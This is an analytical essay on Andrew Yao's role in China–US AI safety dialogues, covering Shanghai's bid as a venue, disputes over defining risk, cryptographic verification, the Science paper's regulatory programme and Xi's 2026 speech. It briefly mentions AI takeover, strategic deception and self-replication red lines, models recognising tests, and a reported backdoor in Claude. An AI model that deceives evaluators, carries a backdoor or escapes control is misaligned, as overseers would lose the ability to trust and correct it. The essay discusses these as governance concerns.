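Days after the fourth dialogue, Yao argued, in Jin's paraphrase, that Shanghai has "timely opportunities, geographical advantages, and human resources", can attract experts from overseas and could become one of the world's most important centres for AI safety governance. The quoted phrase is probably a translation of the Chinese idiom *tianshi, dili, renhe* (天时地利人和), which means roughly that the time, place and people are all favourable. Yao was born in Shanghai and was speaking to a Shanghai-based outlet at a conference the city hosts, so some local pride was to be expected.

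Shanghai does have some advantages as a meeting place. WAIC already brings foreign scientists, Chinese companies and senior officials together there every July. Concordia AI reports that before the 2025 conference, Hinton, Yao and two former American technology executives met Chen Jining, Shanghai's party secretary and one of the 24 members of the Politburo. Few other cities could offer access to such a senior official. In 2026 WAIC added an academic conference, WAICA, with Yao as its chair. Wang Shihan writes in *China Newsweek* that China had not previously run a top international AI conference of its own.

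Government backing helps get officials to attend, but it also makes Shanghai less neutral. The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization started work there in 2026, and Xiao writes that some people in Washington saw it as China's answer to Pax Silica, an American-led group on AI supply chains. Xiao also says that Chinese and American researchers are getting fewer chances to meet, and that some may worry that attending an honest technical discussion could make later travel harder. Xiao proposes online platforms and meetings in third countries.

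Singapore already offers a venue. In May 2026 it held its second international exchange on AI safety research, which led to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). IDAIS has met three times in Europe, twice in China and never in the United States. Yao's argument is stronger as a case for making Shanghai one regular venue than for making it the centre.

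### Who decides what is dangerous?

Dong (2025), in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, offers an explanation for why so many joint warnings have produced so little cooperation. Dong Ting, a security scholar at Tsinghua, argues that states now compete over how to define AI risk. Anyone can measure a nuclear weapon's blast radius, but nobody can say as definitely whether the greatest danger from AI is unemployment, discrimination or a takeover, so each power promotes the definition that suits it. In Dong's account, American talk of existential risk from "frontier models" presents Silicon Valley as both the source of the danger and an essential partner in controlling it. Europe talks about trustworthy AI, where its regulators have experience. China says that AI safety is a global public good, which challenges Western dominance.

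The history of the dialogues fits this scheme badly, because the vocabulary is much less divided by country than Dong suggests. In 2023, a mostly Western group called AI safety a global public good in a text that also warned of an existential risk to humanity. Yao and three other scientists working in China signed it. By July 2026, Xi Jinping was talking about measures to "forestall loss of control" in a speech that MIRI quotes.

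Dong (2026) is more convincing about who sets the tests. *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* points out that Beijing can't separate an evaluation system built around American companies' closed models from those companies' interests. Washington gets little reassurance from a safety pledge that no outsider can check. Dong argues that scientists in China, the United States and elsewhere should build verification methods together without waiting for trust, as arms-control negotiators did during the Cold War with seismic monitoring and inspections.

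This is work for cryptographers, because modern cryptography, as Dong notes, can prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. Secure multi-party computation, from Yao's own field, could have a further use, though he isn't on record as proposing it. If a Chinese laboratory had a secret set of test questions and an American company had a secret model, they could compute the model's score together without the laboratory seeing the weights or the company seeing the questions. This is the millionaires' problem with a test and a model in place of two fortunes. The calculation would be very slow for the largest models, and even a correct score would be misleading if the model had recognised the test. Dong raises this second problem too, and concludes that verification has to be continuous.

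### What would a country share?

Hinton argued for cooperation at WAIC 2025. "People cooperate when interests are aligned," he told Jin and Qian (2025), in *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC*. He said every country wants to prevent AI from taking over, so any country that found a good way to do so would gladly share it. He suggested that each country do its own research on making AI beneficial and share the results, so that none would have to open its laboratories to the others.

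Whether a government would really share depends on a trade-off. Suppose sharing the method lowers the chance that a rival loses control of its AI by *d*, that such an accident would cost the discoverer *L*, and that keeping the secret is worth *V*. Then sharing pays if

d × L > V.

Hinton takes *L* to be enormous because a runaway AI would not stop at a border, so even a small *d* is enough. But a leader who regards AI takeover as science fiction will put *d* close to zero and keep the secret. Hinton's argument therefore works only if governments first agree about the danger, and Dong's point is that they are competing over that question.

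*V* is also a problem, because safety research can make AI more capable. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the model is trained to give the kind they prefer. Researchers developed the technique partly to align AI with what people want, but it also helped turn text predictors into chatbots that millions of people use. A country that shared such a method would be helping a competitor. Other knowledge is risky to share because it could help people cause harm. For example, a detailed test of whether a model can help build a pathogen may teach the reader something about building one. The London signatories acknowledged this risk and asked that research on biological defences avoid advancing offensive capabilities as a by-product.

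The best reply is to share selectively. Accident reports, verification methods and agreed red lines do little to make a rival's model smarter, and they are much of what participants in the dialogues ask for. New training methods are a harder case. Hinton's confidence about sharing them looks premature unless the method improves control far more than capability.

### Signatures and laboratories

None of the five statements binds a laboratory, even one whose staff have signed. Zhang Peng, the head of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, signed in Beijing, according to IDAIS. Sam Bowman of Anthropic and Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the Chinese start-up Stepfun, signed in Shanghai.

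The fate of the Beijing red line on cyberattacks is discouraging. In March 2024 the signatories said that no AI system should be able to carry out seriously damaging attacks on its own. Two years later the London group wrote that some leading systems could already carry out offensive operations that used to take specialists weeks, and could find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and browser. This is close to the full autonomy the Beijing group had in mind, though perhaps not quite there. The London text doesn't mention the earlier red line.

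Still, the signatories seem to have learned from this. In London they asked governments and developers to set thresholds for testing and delayed release "through a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". Their ideas also appear in at least one laboratory's rules. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which had just co-hosted the fourth dialogue, published a risk framework with Concordia AI. It sets red lines for dangers such as cyberattacks, self-replication and strategic deception, and the accompanying technical report describes tests of 18 leading models against them. The dialogues may not deserve the credit, since the laboratory's director had proposed his own red lines a year earlier, but laboratories can adopt a rule more easily once it is written down.

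Contact between the scientists has continued on a smaller scale. In March 2026 Fynn Heide, who runs the Safe AI Forum, led a delegation to Yao's College of AI at Tsinghua for a seminar on AI safety. Xiao wrote in August that the main obstacles to such work are "less technical than political".

Political relations were already getting worse by then. Xiao recounts that after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its model Kimi K3, an argument intensified in Washington over whether Chinese companies had distilled American models. Distilling means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, suggested sanctions against Chinese AI companies, and China's commerce ministry complained of double standards. Alibaba banned internal use of Anthropic's Claude after China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in it. Xiao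 fears that tit-for-tat moves like these could undermine the official dialogue the two governments had agreed to restart.

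## What does he ask of governments?

Yao was much blunter at the opening of WAIC on 4 July 2024 than in his keynote on safety governance the same day. "We have suddenly found a way to create a new species," he said, and "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated." The quotation appears in a study for the Carnegie Endowment by Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*. He plainly wanted somebody to act, but he has said much less about who should do what.

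At the same conference, Sun reports, Yao said that dealing with data-security risks takes governments, lawyers, economists and people from every industry as well as scientists. That is sensible, since a cryptographer can limit what a model leaks but can't decide who pays for a leak. In the keynote, according to Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, he wanted China to use its strengths to build a governance framework suited to its own circumstances. The organiser's summary doesn't specify which strengths he meant or what the framework would require. In the published accounts of his own talks, Yao never asks a government to register models, make testing compulsory or spend a stated amount on research. The closest he comes is calling for basic theoretical research, which presumably needs public money.

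*Shanghai Kicks Off 2025 WAIC, Spotlighting Innovation, Ethics, and International Collaboration* (zhangxinyue, 2025) reports that Yao called for fairer access to AI and warned of a growing digital divide if a few nations or corporations keep its development to themselves. Premier Li Qiang made a similar appeal at the conference's opening, asking for AI to be a public good instead of a technological monopoly.

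Wider access can conflict with safety. A regulator can watch five companies more easily than five thousand, and once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall them. Developers could keep the weights and let poorer countries use the model over the internet, but those countries would still depend on the few that Yao was worried about. He hasn't said publicly how he would balance access and safety.

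### The programme he signed

The paper in *Science* is far more specific. Bengio and colleagues, including Yao, estimated that only 1 to 3% of AI publications were about safety. Like the Oxford signatories, they wanted at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety. Governments could also offer prizes, or commit in advance to buying something that doesn't exist yet, such as a reliable test for deception. Taxpayers would then pay only for successful work, but someone would first have to define what counts as success. Companies could also easily meet a spending target by relabeling work they were already doing, as long as it had something to do with making models behave as intended.

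Their argument for acting early depends on speed. In 2024 they wrote that investment in training the best models was tripling every year, while chips were becoming 1.4 times more cost-effective and training algorithms 2.5 times more efficient. If these gains multiply, the effective computing power behind the best models grows by

3 × 1.4 × 2.5 = 10.5

times a year, or about 110 times in two years. A law that took two years to pass would then apply to models very different from those its drafters knew.

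Bengio and colleagues therefore want rules that take effect automatically when AI reaches a certain capability, and that relax if progress slows. A government might decide now, for example, that any developer whose model can break into computers unaided must have security good enough to keep out another state's hackers. Someone who expects slow progress can support such a rule, because it would impose little burden if they are right. Capability is hard to measure, and tests can miss a dangerous ability, so Bengio and colleagues ask for large safety margins.

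They also want expert regulators with the authority to act quickly and far more funding than almost any government was planning to provide. These regulators would leave small, predictable models mostly alone and concentrate on the few most powerful systems. Developers would register key information about those systems and report incidents, and the law would protect whistleblowers. Outside auditors would have access from the start of development, including to a model's inner workings, and could train the model further themselves. They would need to do this because a model that refuses to help make a weapon may still be capable of it. A little extra training can remove the refusal and show the auditor what help a thief could get from the model.

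The developer would bear the burden of proof, as in aviation and medical devices. It would submit a safety case, a structured argument that lists the dangers, describes the safeguards and makes claims that evidence could refute. The government would set the acceptable level of risk and have experts check the argument. Like the Beijing red lines, this approach would allow the proofs Yao wants but not require them.

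Legal liability would give companies a reason to be careful. Suppose an accident would do 1 billion of damage, and a test costing 10 million cuts its chance from 3% to 1%. The test prevents 20 million of expected damage, so it is worth doing, but a company that won't have to pay for the accident saves 10 million by skipping it. If the company is liable, testing becomes the cheaper choice. The incentive weakens when the damage exceeds what the company could pay, and nobody can sue after an extinction. For exceptionally capable systems, Bengio and colleagues want governments to be ready to license development, restrict what the systems may do on their own, and halt work on them.

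The Chinese translation that Tsinghua published is milder in places than the English text Yao signed. It leaves out whistleblower protections and incident reporting. It says regulators "can require" outside audits (可以要求), where the English says they "can and should require" them, and it says governments manage the development of the strongest systems (进行管理) rather than license it. The translators may just have been in a hurry, since they kept the power to halt development and the warning about "pervasive surveillance".

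### How much does his signature show?

Yao was one of 25 authors, according to Tsinghua University's *我院薛澜教授加入25位专家学者联名在Science杂志发表重磅文章《人工智能飞速进步背景下的极端风险管理》* (2024). He accepted the paper as a whole by signing it, though he may have written none of it or may dislike parts of it. But he has put his name to similar demands more than once. In the Oxford statement of October 2023, published by the Center for Human-Compatible AI, he and the other signatories recommended compulsory registration of models above a certain capability and independent audits of their developers. He very probably supports rules of this kind, but nothing shows how much he cares about any one of them.

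DIGITIMES lists Yao among more than a hundred experts who, in October 2025, signed an open letter calling for a pause in the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. This is the most drastic thing he has asked of governments, since only they could enforce such a pause. In a WAIC interview three months earlier, he had named no measures.

### An institute without a staff

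The main official-looking body that Yao helped to build is CnAISDA. It was launched in February 2025 alongside the Paris AI Action Summit, at an event that Yao's Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute hosted with a Tsinghua institute led by the policy scholar Xue Lan. Some accounts date it to June 2025, probably because the Carnegie study came out on 16 June, but Concordia AI had already reported the launch in a newsletter of 2 April.

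Singer and colleagues trace the idea of a Chinese AI safety institute to November 2023, when Britain and the United States announced theirs. Several Chinese groups then competed to become China's version, and websites appeared that claimed the title. China eventually formed a network of existing institutions, so the government did not have to choose among them. Its members include the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, research groups under the industry ministry, and Tsinghua, whose address and telephone number the network uses.

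CnAISDA's main job is to represent China abroad. When Singer and colleagues wrote, it had no visible staff or budget of its own and didn't test models itself, although some of its members did. Britain's institute started with £50 million a year and more than 100 staff. Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, says CnAISDA has government support, but it isn't clear which part of the government gave it. Its name puts "safety" before "development" in English but after it in Chinese.

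At the launch, CnAISDA presented a document proposing that scientists and governments agree on red lines. In the English version, they would also set "early warning thresholds" for AI that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. In the Chinese version, they would give early warning (预警), but thresholds aren't mentioned. The difference matters because a threshold would commit somebody to a number.

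### Xi's letter and Xi's speech

Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, calls Yao perhaps China's most respected computer scientist and writes that his word carries weight in policy circles. Sheehan adds that academics fill many of the government's advisory bodies and have more say over AI policy than their American counterparts. TIME's *Andrew Yao* (2024) credits him with an "indelible imprint" on China's approach to AI, but its examples are his students' companies and the institutes he founded, not laws or regulations.

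A letter that Xi Jinping sent Yao in June 2024 shows that Xi values him as a scientist and teacher, but it is not evidence that Xi takes his advice on AI risk. Yao had written first, describing his 20 years of teaching and research in China, as Xinhua's *Xi replies to Tsinghua professor, urging more contributions to education, science* (2024) explains. Xi praised that work and asked him to keep training talent and to help make China self-reliant in science and technology. The full Chinese text mentions neither AI nor safety. Yao's response to the press was also about talent and interdisciplinary research, Zhao (2024) reports in *President's reply seen as great honor for academic*.

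Two years later, on 17 July 2026, Xi gave the keynote at WAIC, and parts of it sound much like Yao. In the text printed by People's Daily (2026), Xi asks how humans should get along with machines that begin to think, and how everyone can benefit when the divide keeps widening. He also called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control", as MIRI quotes him. Bengio and colleagues had asked for much the same, but specified details such as who does the auditing and what access auditors get.

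No source credits Yao with any of this, and the wording has other origins. Sheehan traces the phrase about human control to a set of ethical norms issued in 2021 by a government committee chaired by Xue. Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative repeated it in October 2023, before the Oxford statement came out. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments on the speech, Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group suggests instead that the tone changed because Chinese models had nearly caught up with the best, and a country that wants to lead has to engage with other countries' worries.

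Xi may not mean the same thing by control, either. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies notes in the same collection that the word can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. She thinks this was Xi's first known mention of loss of control specific to AI, but doubts it shows concern about alignment as safety researchers understand it. Xi and the Oxford signatories differ on open-source models, which anyone can download. The signatories wanted governments to register even open-source copies of powerful models, whereas Xi encouraged open source.

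### Reading what Chinese experts say in public

Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, which discusses three of Yao's peers, offers a sensible rule for how much to infer from a Chinese scientist's public statements. Prominent people generally avoid contradicting the Communist Party's guidelines, and some repeat messages they have been told to promote. But where the leadership hasn't made up its mind, experts have considerable freedom, so what they choose to say is some indication of what they think.

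The same idea in terms of odds is

odds of belief after the statement = odds before × Pr(statement if he believes it) / Pr(statement if he doesn't).

Yao's remark about the digital divide is weak evidence. The premier took the same position at the same event, so Yao might well have said it either way, and the fraction is close to 1. His warning of July 2024 is much better evidence. Sheehan reports that experts openly disagreed at that conference. Gao Wen, a leading computer scientist at Peking University, called AGI a distant possibility, while Yao wanted research to shift urgently towards safety. If there was an official line, at least one of them was not following it. The superintelligence letter is probably good evidence too, although the subject was not off limits. In February 2026 China Daily published an interview about the letter by a People's Daily commentator, in *Superintelligence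 development* (2026). Since Xi's speech, a Chinese expert who warns about loss of control is repeating the leader, so the same warning is now weaker evidence.

Logogram also considers whether some experts talk about safety out of vanity, to join a global class of farsighted scientists. This is more likely when their interest is recent and shallow. The explanation doesn't fit Yao well, because he already had a Turing Award when he first publicly mentioned the subject, which Sheehan dates to around 2020.

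His silence on specific laws is harder to interpret. He may have no firm views on licensing, or he may prefer to advise governments about it in private.

### One country's framework and everyone's rules

Yao wants a framework suited to China, and he has also signed repeated calls for international coordination. Whether these fit together depends on the risk. If one country protects medical records badly, most of the harm stays there. A dangerous model can do damage anywhere. Suppose two countries build such models, with yearly chances of a global disaster of 1% and 20%. If the risks are independent, the total is

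1 − 0.99 × 0.80 = 20.8%.

Even if the careful country eliminated its own risk, the world would still face a 20% risk. At the forum where Yao gave his keynote, Duncan Cass-Beggs of the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, therefore called for binding global agreements through the United Nations.

Chinese policy leans the other way. DigiChina points out that the Chinese internet regulator's initiative on AI agents, released around WAIC 2026, has a section on "respecting diverse governance models". Such diversity is harmless if countries agree on the limits and differ only in how they enforce them. A national version of an agreement can even bring in more companies. Singer and colleagues report that three Chinese developers signed the safety commitments from the 2024 Seoul summit, while 17 signed a domestic counterpart.

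Countries run into trouble when they use the same words for different tests. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require safety evaluations, but these mainly check for politically sensitive content. A model could pass them and still help someone make a pathogen, so a foreign regulator would have little reason to accept the result.
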